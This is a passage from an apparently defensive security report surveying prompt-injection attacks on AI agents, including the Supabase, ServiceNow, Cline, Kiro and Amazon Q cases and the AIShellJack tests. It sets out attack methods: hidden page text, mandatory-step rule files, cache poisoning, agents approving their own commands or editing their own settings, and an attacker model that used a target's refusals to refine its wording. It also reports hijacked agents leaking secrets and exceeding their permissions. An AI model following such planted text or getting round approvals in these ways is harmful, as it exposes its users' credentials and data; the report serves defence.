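| Agent | The model with five simple tools | Claude Code connected to Cloudflare |
| Trials | 160 | Reported only as "9 out of 10" or 90% |
| What counted as success | The planted command, word for word | Takeover of the domain |
| Result | 0% | 90% |

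Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the Tenet and LogJack results. Even if Tenet ran only ten trials, nine successes would give a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to nearly 100%, far above the 2.3% upper limit for Sonnet in LogJack.

Different definitions of success explain part of the gap. Tenet's attack succeeds if the agent changes the DNS records as the attacker wants, however it words the request to Cloudflare. LogJack's influence rate is a fairer comparison because it also counts dangerous commands that the model wrote itself, but Sonnet's 19.4% is still far below 90%.

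The most important difference is probably that Tenet could tailor its text. Shah's texts were fixed, whereas Tenet could keep rewriting its text for a single task until it worked, and then report how often the finished version succeeded. Choosing the best of LogJack's 32 texts would not have produced Tenet's result, because none of them got Sonnet to run the planted command in any of five trials. Tenet must have had a better text, an easier setting or both.

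SecurityWeek describes one method that Tenet used to improve the wording of its attacks. In a laboratory test, the researchers ran two AI sessions, an attacker and a target, with memory switched off so that neither knew about the other. Whenever the target refused, the attacker used the refusal to work out what wording the target might accept, and it eventually got the target to carry out the attack. Tenet does not say that this method produced the text for the Cloudflare test. The laboratory test shows how a model that explains its refusals can help an attacker, which a benchmark with fixed texts cannot measure.

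The setting may matter as well. Claude Code has its own instructions and is built to finish tasks, and Tenet's analyst had asked for a review of security events, where a scanner's finding would seem normal. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 also gave very different results in different settings. Changing a DNS record may look more routine than some of the actions requested in LogJack's texts, such as sending data to an outsider. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in the Datadog demonstration Sonnet 4.6 downloaded and ran an unknown package, which is close to LogJack's remote-code attacks. The example.com addresses in LogJack's commands may also have made the attacks easier to recognize.

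Researchers could separate these explanations by testing Tenet's text in LogJack's simple environment and LogJack's texts in Claude Code. If Tenet's text still worked with five simple tools, its wording would be the main cause. Until somebody does this, LogJack's zero is best read as a result about its 32 texts. The confidence interval covers more trials with those same texts and doesn't limit how well a new text might work. Tenet's 90% doesn't show how the newest models would do either, because Anthropic had already released Sonnet 5 by the time of the talk.

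### What the platforms replied

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one specific string from Tenet's test. An attacker can get around such a filter by using different words.

Sentry is right that it cannot reliably tell malicious error reports from legitimate ones without rejecting many that its customers need. The reports come from visitors' browsers, so an attacker could see any secret that Sentry put in the page to prove a report was genuine. An attacker can also trigger a real error whose message contains the planted text.

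Sentry has more control over what happens after an error report arrives. It could remove the formatting that makes an attacker's "Resolution" look like Sentry's own advice, or clearly mark which parts of a report came from outside. It could also stop Seer from recommending a package that only the error report mentions. The attack would still be possible, because the model would still read the text. But the argument that the fault lies with other companies' agents is weaker for Seer, which is Sentry's own product.

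Tenet also reported its findings to Datadog and Cloudflare in June. SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine quote no reply from either company. Tenet told SC Media that the platforms acknowledge a "design reality" that they cannot fix on their side, and that everything fixable had been fixed before the talk. This is Tenet's account, and it supports Tenet's case for buying protection elsewhere.

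### What agent-jackstop restricts

Tenet released a free, open-source tool called agent-jackstop, which works with Cursor and Claude Code. SC Media lists four restrictions:

- The agent has no outbound network access unless the user allows it.
- A person has to approve any command before it runs.
- The agent's instructions tell it to treat the output of its tools as untrusted.
- Programs that the agent starts cannot read stored credentials.

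The network rule is well suited to the Sentry and Datadog attacks because both have to download a package and send stolen data out, and Tenet says this rule alone stops both steps. The rule on credentials limits the damage if a malicious package runs anyway. The written instruction is the weakest of the four measures, because agents in Tenet's own tests ran the planted code despite being told to ignore untrusted data.

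These restrictions may do less against the Cloudflare attack, because it needs no download or stolen password and the agent has to be able to reach Cloudflare to do its job. Much depends on whether the approval rule covers changes made through MCP tools as well as terminal commands. If it does, the analyst sees a request to change a DNS record and has to notice that reviewing blocked traffic shouldn't require that change. A safer setup would give the reviewing agent only the connection for reading Cloudflare's records. The tool also doesn't protect Codex, which Tenet attacked successfully, or agents that run on a vendor's servers, such as Seer.

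Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, can restrict which servers the agent contacts, but Tenet found a flaw in this restriction. An attacker could take an access token with broad permissions from their own copy of the application and hide it in a document. When the victim asked Claude to analyse the document, the planted text got the agent to present that token, and the gateway that controls outgoing traffic accepted it. The agent could then send the victim's data to the attacker. Anthropic fixed the flaw before the talk.

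Tenet argues that sandboxes and better prompts are not enough, and that companies need software that watches what an agent is about to do and can stop it. Tenet sells this kind of software. Its argument is somewhat persuasive for the Cloudflare attack, where each step is permitted and only the combination is suspicious. But the software would have to tell a malicious DNS change from the many legitimate ones that engineers ask their agents to make.

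## Support tickets and bug reports: Supabase, ServiceNow and Cline

To steal data through Sentry or Datadog, Tenet's researchers first had to get the agent to install a package. A support ticket can make theft simpler because the person who files it can usually read the replies. If text planted in the ticket gets an agent to look up a secret, the agent can reveal it in a reply. A ticket is also a request for help, so an instruction inside it looks less out of place than one in a username or a web address.

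### A customer's ticket and a key that skips the access rules

Supabase hosts databases for web and mobile applications. Many of these applications query the database directly from a customer's browser, which is safe only if the database itself limits what each customer can see. It does this through row-level security. The developer writes a policy for each table, for example that customers may read only the tickets they filed. When a query arrives, the database checks each row against the policy and the signed token that identifies the user, and returns only the rows that pass. The key in the browser can be public because it gives no access beyond what the policies allow, as Supabase's *Securing your data* explains.

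A company's own servers sometimes need access to every row, for instance to send out invoices. For this, Supabase provides secret keys that bypass the policies, including one for a role called service_role. It tells developers never to put these keys in a browser.

In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis showed what can happen when an agent has that kind of access. Willison (2025) summarises the demonstration in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. Pomerium, which sells a gateway for controlling agents, describes the three roles in it in *When AI Has Root*. The customer could only create tickets and add messages to them. The human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer used Cursor, which connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server as service_role and could run any query on any table.

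The attacker posed as a customer and filed a ticket with instructions for the agent to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Nothing happened until the developer asked Cursor to show the latest ticket. The agent looked up the structure of the database and fetched the ticket's messages. It then ran two more queries, one to read every row of the private table and one to insert the rows into the ticket. The attacker refreshed the page and saw the tokens.

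The attack worked because the AI agent read the ticket through an account with more access than a support worker has. A support worker who fell for the same message could not have carried out its instructions, because the support role cannot access the table.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it says is still fully enforced. It adds that an MCP server may operate with higher privileges, as this one did. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because the database applies its policies to every role except those that are exempt, such as service_role.

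The Supabase case was a demonstration, although *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, lists it as an incident. Supabase wrote in September 2025 that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. The review points out that normal support work never touches the table of tokens, so a monitoring system could have detected the first query without understanding the ticket.

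### What Supabase changed

Supabase wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the data. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which are more likely to follow such commands, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Supabase says these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it.

Read-only mode is a stronger control. Supabase's instructions already recommended it when General Analysis published its findings, and it would have stopped this attack because the agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket. Willison explains this with the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that may be malicious, and a way to send data out. Supabase's server could supply all three through a single connection. Read-only mode removes the third, but only for the database. An agent that can also send email or post to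 a public website can still send the data out, and Supabase calls prompt injection its main concern even in read-only mode.

Supabase has softened its advice on production data, the live data of real customers. In September 2025 it told developers never to connect an agent to this data, and its documentation from that autumn, *Model context protocol (MCP)*, repeated the warning. A newer version allows the connection when a task requires evidence from production. It recommends limiting the agent to one project, read-only mode, a restricted set of tools and the narrowest query that can answer the question. It also advises that an agent monitoring a system unattended stop and report a recommendation instead of changing anything.

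The old rule was safer but hard to follow. An agent can't diagnose a fault in a live system from a test database, and Supabase had already admitted that many of its customers build directly on their production databases.

The readme for the Supabase server recommends read-only mode and access to a single project, but both are options in the server's web address, so customers can still miss them. Supabase's website includes them in the address it provides for copying. Without them, the agent can write to the database and reach every project in the account.

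Supabase has also added a confirmation step for destructive database commands, but it works only in some client programs. It probably would not have stopped the ticket attack, since adding a message to a ticket is not destructive. The approval that most MCP clients request before each tool call is more likely to stop such an attack. A developer who reads the first query will see that it opens a table of access tokens, which has nothing to do with showing a ticket. Supabase recommends keeping this approval on, but warns that people tire of it and that part of a request may be off screen.

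### ServiceNow: one agent recruits another

ServiceNow sells software in which large organisations keep IT tickets and many other records. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that can use one another to complete tasks. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found that text in a ticket could exploit this ability. Its researcher Aaron Costello calls this form of indirect injection through stored records "second-order prompt injection".

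Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises incident tickets, and the other can read, create and update records in many tables. Costello then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's.

As that user, Costello filed a ticket and wrote in its description that, to complete its task, the agent first had to read the description of another ticket, which the user was not allowed to see, and copy it into this one. Costello added that if the agent could not do this itself, it could look for other agents that could.

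The administrator then asked for help with the ticket, and the first agent read the description. Two background components, one that manages the work and assigns tasks and another that searches for a suitable agent when a task needs one, brought in the agent that could edit records. That agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, and the user opened the ticket and read the text.

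Each agent acted with the administrator's rights, because Now Assist agents by default use the rights of whoever started the session. This is often the safer design, in line with what Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend for agents that answer staff questions, because it stops a curious user from exceeding their own rights through the agent. It did not help here because the person asking was honest, and the attacker only had to wait for somebody with more rights to ask about the ticket.

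In other tests, more complex text led agents to give a user the administrator role, or to email the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni gives no success rates, so the tests show that the attack can work but not how reliably.

### Three defaults, and behaviour that ServiceNow intended

The recruitment depends on three settings, all of which are on by default:

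- The language model has to support agent discovery, as both of the models that customers could choose did.
- The agents have to belong to the same team. ServiceNow puts agents in one team automatically when a customer deploys them to the same channel.
- Each agent has to be discoverable, and ServiceNow marks it as such when the customer publishes it.

An administrator can therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one simply by publishing both in the same place. AppOmni reports that most administrators do not know about the background components that pass tasks between agents.

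ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow can fairly argue that no access rule failed, since the administrator was allowed to copy the text. Its defaults are harder to defend, because agents could still cooperate if customers had to put them in a team deliberately, and somebody would then have decided that the summarising agent needed to work with an agent that can edit records.

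AppOmni recommends putting agents with different tasks on separate teams, so that a misled agent can recruit only agents with similar powers. It also recommends supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action, for any tool that changes records or sends email. It says the attacks succeed only when tools run without such review. One system setting can override supervised mode by making all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any one of them does, but it is off by default. AppOmni also recommends monitoring what agents do, and it sells a product for this. AppOmni (2025) announced the product on 19 November, the same month the press covered the research.

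### AI agents in build pipelines

Software projects that take bug reports from the public face the same problem. Many keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a bug by opening an issue. They also use GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs when something happens in the project. These jobs make up the build pipeline, which tests, packages and publishes the software. Busy projects have added AI agents to the pipeline to sort and answer incoming issues. Such an agent reads text written by strangers while running on a machine that is part of the publishing system.

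Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reports that Aikido Security, which sells code-scanning tools, found this pattern in many projects. A job inserts the text of an issue, a proposed code change or a commit message into the prompt of an agent that has valuable credentials and tools that can use them. Aikido found that at least five Fortune 500 companies had this vulnerable setup, but does not report that anyone attacked them.

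Its main example is Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent whose project used a Gemini model to sort issues. Aikido's researchers tested a private copy of the project with test credentials. They opened an issue that complained about a broken login button and then added what looked like extra instructions from the project. The model followed them and wrote two secret keys into the text of the issue, which anyone could have read on the real project. Google fixed the problem within four days of the report.

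The Gemini agent could run only a handful of commands, such as viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but it had access to secrets and could publish them by editing a public issue. The developers had also stored the issue's text in a variable, which is the standard way to keep it from running as a command. The model could still read the text, as it can with escaped characters in logs.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex action have safer defaults, refusing to run for people who lack permission to change the project's code. A project that wants an agent to answer the public has to switch that restriction off. Daelman calls doing so in Claude Code Action extremely dangerous. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start such a job could almost always get a privileged GitHub token, even when the attacker's text was not in the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools.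 Codex is vulnerable only if a second unsafe setting is also in place. CyberScoop quotes Daelman's warning that Gemini was "not an isolated case".

### From the title of a bug report to Cline's release tokens

The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations, switched that restriction off. On 21 December 2025 they added a job in which Claude Opus 4.5 answered every new issue. Any GitHub user could start the job, and Claude could run shell commands. Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days and later described it in *Clinejection* (2026).

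The job copied the title of each issue into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message from a tool and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package seemed to come from Cline's own project but was in a copy that an attacker could control. It contained a script that ran during installation, before Claude could inspect the code. In tests on a private copy of the project, Claude installed the package every time, though Khan does not say how many tests there were.

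Opus 4.5 resisted single attacks far better in the benchmark that The Decoder reported. The position of the text may explain part of the difference. Cline's job put the title in the prompt, next to the developers' instructions, while most tests of indirect injection put the planted text in content the model fetches.

Running code in the triage job gave an attacker little direct access. The job could read Cline's code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. Its only secret was a key for Anthropic's service. The tokens for publishing new versions were in a different job, which built a test release every night.

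The two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that jobs don't have to download them again. A job cannot overwrite a file in the cache, but since November 2025 GitHub has deleted the least recently used files as soon as a project's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. An attacker could fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the real files, and store malicious ones under the same names. Willison (2026) explains that the nightly job would then load the malicious files. Those files would run with access to the publishing tokens and could send the tokens to the attacker.

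Cline used separate tokens for its nightly and regular releases, but a token for the nightly version could also publish the regular one. This was because the stores that distribute Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and npm, which distributes its command-line tool, ties it to the package.

### A wrong token and an unauthorised release

Khan's account and Cline's own, which Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, published a week after the release, agree on the main dates.

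| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach Cline and gets only an automatic ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several of Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts replacing its tokens |
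| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working tokens for Cline, and Khan passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody uses an old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, then withdraws its support for 2.3.0 and revokes the token |

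Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. Its staff checked their work on a management page that listed no active tokens, but that page did not show the exposed one. Cline now tests whether a revoked credential still works.

The only change in the unauthorised version was an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in the eight hours. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), also considers the impact low, because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service.

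The low rating reflects what the attacker chose to install. The same token could have published a program that steals passwords. Khan's attack chain could also reach the tokens for the editor extension, which has far more users, but Cline had successfully replaced those.

### How firmly the flaw is tied to the attack

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the attacker used the flaw Khan had published. But AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the flaw was "reportedly" exploited, and Khan writes only that the attacker "presumably" exploited the same issue. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token. Rizwan explains the flaw when addressing how the release happened, but does not say how the token left Cline's systems.

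The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. The attacker used a token that Khan's chain could reach. The failed nightly jobs showed a sign Khan recognised from Cacheract, a tool he had released for poisoning GitHub caches. The anonymous sender claimed to have a working npm token a week before somebody used one.

The failed jobs are evidence of a poisoned cache, but an attacker must be able to run code in the pipeline before poisoning it. The triage agent let anyone with a GitHub account do this. Khan calls it the most obvious way in but acknowledges that it is unclear whether the intruder used it, and neither Khan nor Rizwan identifies an issue whose title started the attack. The planted text is the likely first step in a real theft, but the public evidence for the later steps is stronger. The failures began before Khan's public disclosure, so if they were part of the attack, the disclosure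 did not give the intruder the idea.

Cline removed its AI triage jobs, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular job and version of the code. Any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell. Rizwan compares the old setup to giving every GitHub user a shell on the build system.

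### Who wrote the text and whose rights the agent used

| | Supabase | ServiceNow | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could write the text | A customer using the support form | A user allowed to file tickets | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| What started the agent | A developer's question about tickets | An administrator's request | The new issue itself |
| Whose rights it used | Those of service_role, which skips the access rules | The administrator's | The triage job's, and through the cache those of the release job |
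| Harm | Demonstrated on a test system | Demonstrated on a test system | A real unauthorised release, probably through this flaw |

Cline was the most exposed of the three because each new issue started the agent, so an attacker could try one title after another without waiting for anyone else to act. The ServiceNow attack needed an account inside the organisation and an administrator who happened to ask about the right ticket, so the danger comes mainly from employees, contractors and intruders who have already taken over an ordinary account.

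The cases also call for different kinds of review. In the Supabase demonstration, checking the agent's own permissions would have revealed the problem at once, since it could read and write every table. The same check would have found much less in the other two cases, because ServiceNow's first agent only summarised tickets, and Cline's triage job could neither change the code nor read the publishing tokens. Reviewers would have had to trace what each could reach indirectly, through an automatically assigned team for ServiceNow and a shared folder of cached files for Cline.

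## Project files and settings: AIShellJack, Kiro and Amazon Q Developer

Changing an agent's configuration files is a more powerful attack than planting text in a ticket, because the agent is supposed to follow those files. Text in a ticket has to make a harmful action look like part of the agent's task. Most research on configuration files concerns coding agents. These agents matter for infrastructure because they often run on computers that hold cloud credentials, and because many companies define their servers and networks in code that the agents edit.

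### Instruction files and settings files

Instruction files contain guidance in ordinary language. AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files describe a project to the agent, rule files for Cursor set out how to write code, and "skills" explain how to do particular tasks. The software around the model adds this text to the model's input, and the model works out how to apply it. Malicious guidance is therefore a form of prompt injection, and it fails if the model ignores it or refuses to follow it.

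Settings files control the software directly, without going through the model, so the model can't block a malicious entry. They can list the MCP servers to start, the command that starts each one, and the commands the agent may run without approval. In Claude Code, they can also define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session.

Developers often change these settings without noticing. When a developer approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command in a settings file in the project folder, as Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* explains. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 of these files publicly available on GitHub, containing 2,539 passwords, keys and other secrets from the approved commands.

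A settings file is much more dangerous when the agent can edit it, because permission to write files can then become permission to run code. If an agent can write files freely but needs approval to run commands, planted text could get it to add a command to the approved list and then run it without approval. The text could also get it to add an MCP server, whose start command runs as soon as the software loads the new settings. The entry stays in the file after the session ends, so the attack has to succeed only once.

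Several agents had this flaw in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp, could approve commands for itself or add a malicious server to its own settings. Sourcegraph fixed this promptly. Johann Rehberger, who writes the Embrace The Red blog, published a long series of such findings that summer. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* notes that several of the attacks used a permitted file write to gain further privileges.

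Instruction files can also carry an attack from one session to the next. According to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL ran simulations, including one with a team of six coding agents, in which planted text spread between agents through prompt files that the agents could edit and that persisted between sessions. But a model gets another chance to refuse a poisoned instruction when it rereads it, and it has no such chance with a settings entry.

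### AIShellJack: orders in coding rules

Many developers download rule files that somebody else wrote. One popular collection has more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such a file contains an attacker's instructions. Their test framework, AIShellJack, took five rule files from that collection, paired each with a suitable open-source project, and added one attack text at a time.

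Liu and colleagues based their 314 attack texts on a public library of tests for security software. The texts cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. They removed words such as "steal" and "adversary" from the descriptions. Most texts described an action without giving the command, so the agent had to work it out. Each text appeared under a heading that called it a mandatory first step, with debugging as the stated reason. AIShellJack then prompted the agent to refactor (reorganise) the project's code and recorded every command the agent ran.

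The tests covered Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both set to run commands without approval. The results therefore show how often the agents ran the attacker's commands when nobody was checking. A developer who reads each approval request might stop some of those commands.

In Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses the model for the user, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. Liu and colleagues used one of the projects to compare editors and models.

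| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so a model's result in one editor doesn't reliably predict its result in another. When Gemini resisted an attack in Copilot, it usually ran only the commands it needed for ordinary development work.

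An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if the command didn't finish. The researchers checked 339 results by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 99.1%. In 89.6% of the successful attacks, the agent carried out the whole action.

The next table shows which actions succeeded most often in Cursor's automatic mode, averaged over the five projects. Some texts count in more than one row.

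| Type of action | Attack texts | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining initial access | 3 | 93.3% |
| Exploring the system | 56 | 91.1% |
| Damaging or disrupting it | 20 | 83.0% |
| Communicating with the attacker's machines | 17 | 80.0% |
| Collecting data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Running code | 30 | 75.3% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 38 | 71.5% |
| Getting passwords and keys | 39 | 68.2% |
| Avoiding detection | 113 | 67.6% |
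| Keeping access for later | 37 | 62.7% |
| Sending data out | 9 | 55.6% |

The top row is based on only three texts, so the result for exploring the system is more reliable. Exploration commands, such as listing a computer's environment variables, can give an attacker cloud keys. Agents probably ran them so readily because they are a normal part of debugging.

The agents could improve on the attacker's plan by working out steps that a fixed script would have to spell out in advance. When one attack text asked for a search for AWS credentials in files, Cursor searched the whole disk for folders where AWS's tools keep credentials, narrowed the search to users' home folders, and then listed the contents of the credentials folder.

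### Why blunt orders worked in rule files

Blunt orders did badly in most of the tests on logs. For example, none of the ten standard injection phrases worked against the easiest AIOpsDoom target. In AIShellJack, however, a blunt order was essential. Liu and colleagues tried variations on 20 of their texts, 15 of which worked in the original wording. None worked when they removed the heading that made the task mandatory and kept the debugging excuse, while 17 worked when they kept the heading and removed the excuse. The sample is small and covers only one code editor, but the difference is too large to be chance.

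The likely reason is that an instruction looks out of place in a username but normal in a rule file, which consists of instructions. This also makes rule files hard to screen, since a detector that flags instructions to the model would flag every legitimate rule.

The developer's request made little difference. With each of five different requests, the attack worked for 15 to 19 of the 20 texts, even when the request didn't mention the rules, because the agent found and read the file by itself.

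Blocking the agent's direct access to the terminal may not be enough either. In another test, Liu and colleagues told the agent to write the malicious command into the project's source code and then run the program. The code contained the malicious content in 88.2% of 314 trials. A developer who never lets the agent run commands might still run that program. The researchers didn't test whether developers would notice the added line before running the program.

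### Later tests of tool descriptions and README files

The 84% figure is the highest rate for a mid-2025 version of Cursor in its automatic mode. Later tests used different kinds of planted text, so they can't show whether the same attack has become harder.

For *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested seven development tools in November 2025. They put their attacks in tool descriptions, which tell a model what each tool on an MCP server does. Like rule files, these descriptions are guidance that the model reads before it acts. The researchers tried four attacks: reading secret files, logging the user's activity, creating a phishing link, and downloading and running a script.

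Cursor was vulnerable to all four attacks, although it asked for the user's approval before reading the secret files. Cline also ran the downloaded script. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI blocked it, but only because the model refused. None of the seven tools systematically scanned tool descriptions for malicious text. A company that switches to a weaker model could therefore lose most of its protection without changing anything else. The study gives a verdict for each attack on each tool but no success rates, so its results can't be compared directly with AIShellJack's.

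Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test closer to AIShellJack. Researchers added a malicious setup step to 500 README files, which explain how to install and use a project. Agents based on Claude, GPT and Gemini models followed the files and sent private data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases. Direct commands worked about 84% of the time and suggestions less often, which fits the AIShellJack results. When the step was in a document two links away from the README, the attack worked about 91% of the time.

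Fifteen people also reviewed three README files each and flagged anything unusual. None of them found a malicious step, and 40% of the reviews commented only on grammar or wording. Liu and colleagues advise developers to vet outside files before importing them, but this result suggests that developers who only skim the files will miss a lot. Someone looking specifically for steps that send data out might do better.

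### PromptLogger: instruction files that leak data

*AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (Mitiga Labs, 2026) describes a search for malicious files in public projects. Mitiga, which sells security for cloud systems and AI agents, scanned more than 50,000 instruction and settings files between April and June 2026. Some settings switched off approval. Others sent all of a developer's traffic with Claude through somebody else's server, which could record or alter it. Mitiga acknowledges that some developers deliberately choose risky settings in environments they trust. Its collection also included malicious samples it generated itself, so the scan doesn't show how common such files are.

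Mitiga Labs' *PromptLogger* describes six cases from public repositories in which instruction files directed the agent to copy the developer's prompts to an outsider. The files also collected the agent's responses, environment variables, access tokens and details of how the company deployed its software. The rules in one operations project silently ran a command before every response. In other cases, company agent configurations leaked details of the agents' memory, MCP servers and infrastructure.

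An engineer who asks an agent about an outage may include server names, error messages and passwords, so a record of such requests could show an intruder much of the network's layout. The data went to legitimate services, including Supabase and the messaging app Telegram, which a firewall may well allow. Mitiga warns that the behaviour can spread into the agent's memory, the code it writes and automated build jobs. Deleting the original file therefore might not stop the leak.

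These cases are better evidence than a laboratory test that attackers use this method, but Mitiga did not measure exploitation in its scan, and the number of developers who lost data is unknown. Attackers can use a settings file to steal data without involving the model. Mitiga describes a hook that ran a hidden script at the start of every session and sent the computer's credentials to an attacker.

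### Kiro rewrites its own tool settings

Kiro is Amazon's AI code editor. Rehberger tested it on the day of its release in 2025, and Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes two ways an attacker could use planted text to take it over. The text could make Kiro add commands to its own approved list or add a malicious MCP server to its settings.

Amazon's first fix was partial. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), bulletin AWS-2025-019, Kiro has asked for confirmation before these actions in Supervised mode since version 0.1.42, released on 1 August 2025. The bulletin describes no such confirmation for Autopilot mode, which lets the agent work with fewer interruptions and is the default for projects the user trusts.

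Six months later, Nicole Fishbein of the security company Intezer and Eran Segal of Kodem Security found that a web page could still make Kiro rewrite its MCP settings. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes the page they built, which looked like ordinary technical documentation but contained instructions in white text one pixel high. A person saw nothing unusual, but Kiro passed the page's underlying code, including the hidden text, to the model.

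The developer asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions. Kiro requested permission to open an unfamiliar address, and the developer agreed. Hidden text on the page contained instructions to add an MCP server called "telemetry" to Kiro's settings. Kiro wrote the file without requesting approval, loaded the new settings and ran the server's start command. The researchers' program sent out the computer's name, the username and the operating system type every ten seconds. A criminal's program could have done anything the developer could do on that computer.

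Kiro normally asks before running a shell command. This attack avoided that check because Kiro ran the command while starting a server. Kiro protected some other files from changes, but not this settings file. It sometimes warned that the settings had changed and asked for approval, but it loaded them whatever the user answered. The file was in the user's home folder, so the entry would probably have stayed active when the developer moved to another project.

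The attack succeeded within one or two attempts. The developer's request made it easier by telling Kiro to follow the page's instructions. Fishbein argues that an innocent request to summarise documentation would also work, but gives no separate success rate for it. The researchers list tests on versions 0.9.2 and 0.10.16 in Kiro's default configuration, but none in Supervised mode, where the 2025 fix may still have worked.

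They reported the flaw on 11 February 2026. On 3 April, AWS told them that the latest release contained a fix, but did not name the version. They confirmed that the attack no longer worked in version 0.11.130 and published their findings on 20 July. AWS doesn't seem to have told them how the fix works.

Sources disagree about whether the flaw has a CVE number, the standard public identifier for security flaws. Fishbein reports that Amazon decided not to issue one. Vaughan (2026), in *The Kiro MCP Config Rewrite*, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-10591 with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and calls it the third of its kind in Kiro in about a year. The number may have come after Fishbein's post, but Vaughan also misdates that post by two days. Customers can check which version of Kiro they run instead of relying on the CVE number.

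A malicious project can also come with settings that let an attacker run commands without fooling a model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes such a flaw in the software behind the Amazon Q Developer plugins. If a user opened a malicious project and chose to trust it, the plugin could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files. Many editors ask whether to trust a project when it opens, before the developer has had a chance to look at its files. Huang and colleagues describe a related flaw in Cursor, called MCPoison. Once a user had approved an MCP configuration, an attacker could gain lasting control by changing it later.

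### Amazon Q Developer: an order to delete everything

In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, that contained an outsider's instructions to wipe the user's computer and cloud account. The assistant is available as an extension for the editor VS Code, and Red Hot Cyber put its installations at more than 950,000 across all versions.

The intruder got in through a conventional flaw. The extension's code is public, and anyone can propose a change (a pull request). AWS CodeBuild, Amazon's service for building software, could run a proposed change automatically to test it. According to bulletin AWS-2025-016 (AWS, 2025), code in a pull request could copy the project's GitHub access token from the build machine's memory, and an attacker had done this. The token had more permissions than the job needed, so the attacker could use it to change the extension's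 code.

This broadly fits the intruder's claim that they made a pull request in late June from an account with no special access and received administrator credentials. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* found no pull request in June from the account that later made the malicious changes, so the intruder may have used a different account. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, pieced together the following dates from public records.

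| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The intruder puts the malicious prompt in a file that looks like a backup |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The intruder changes the packaging script so that it copies this file into the extension |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0, which includes the change |
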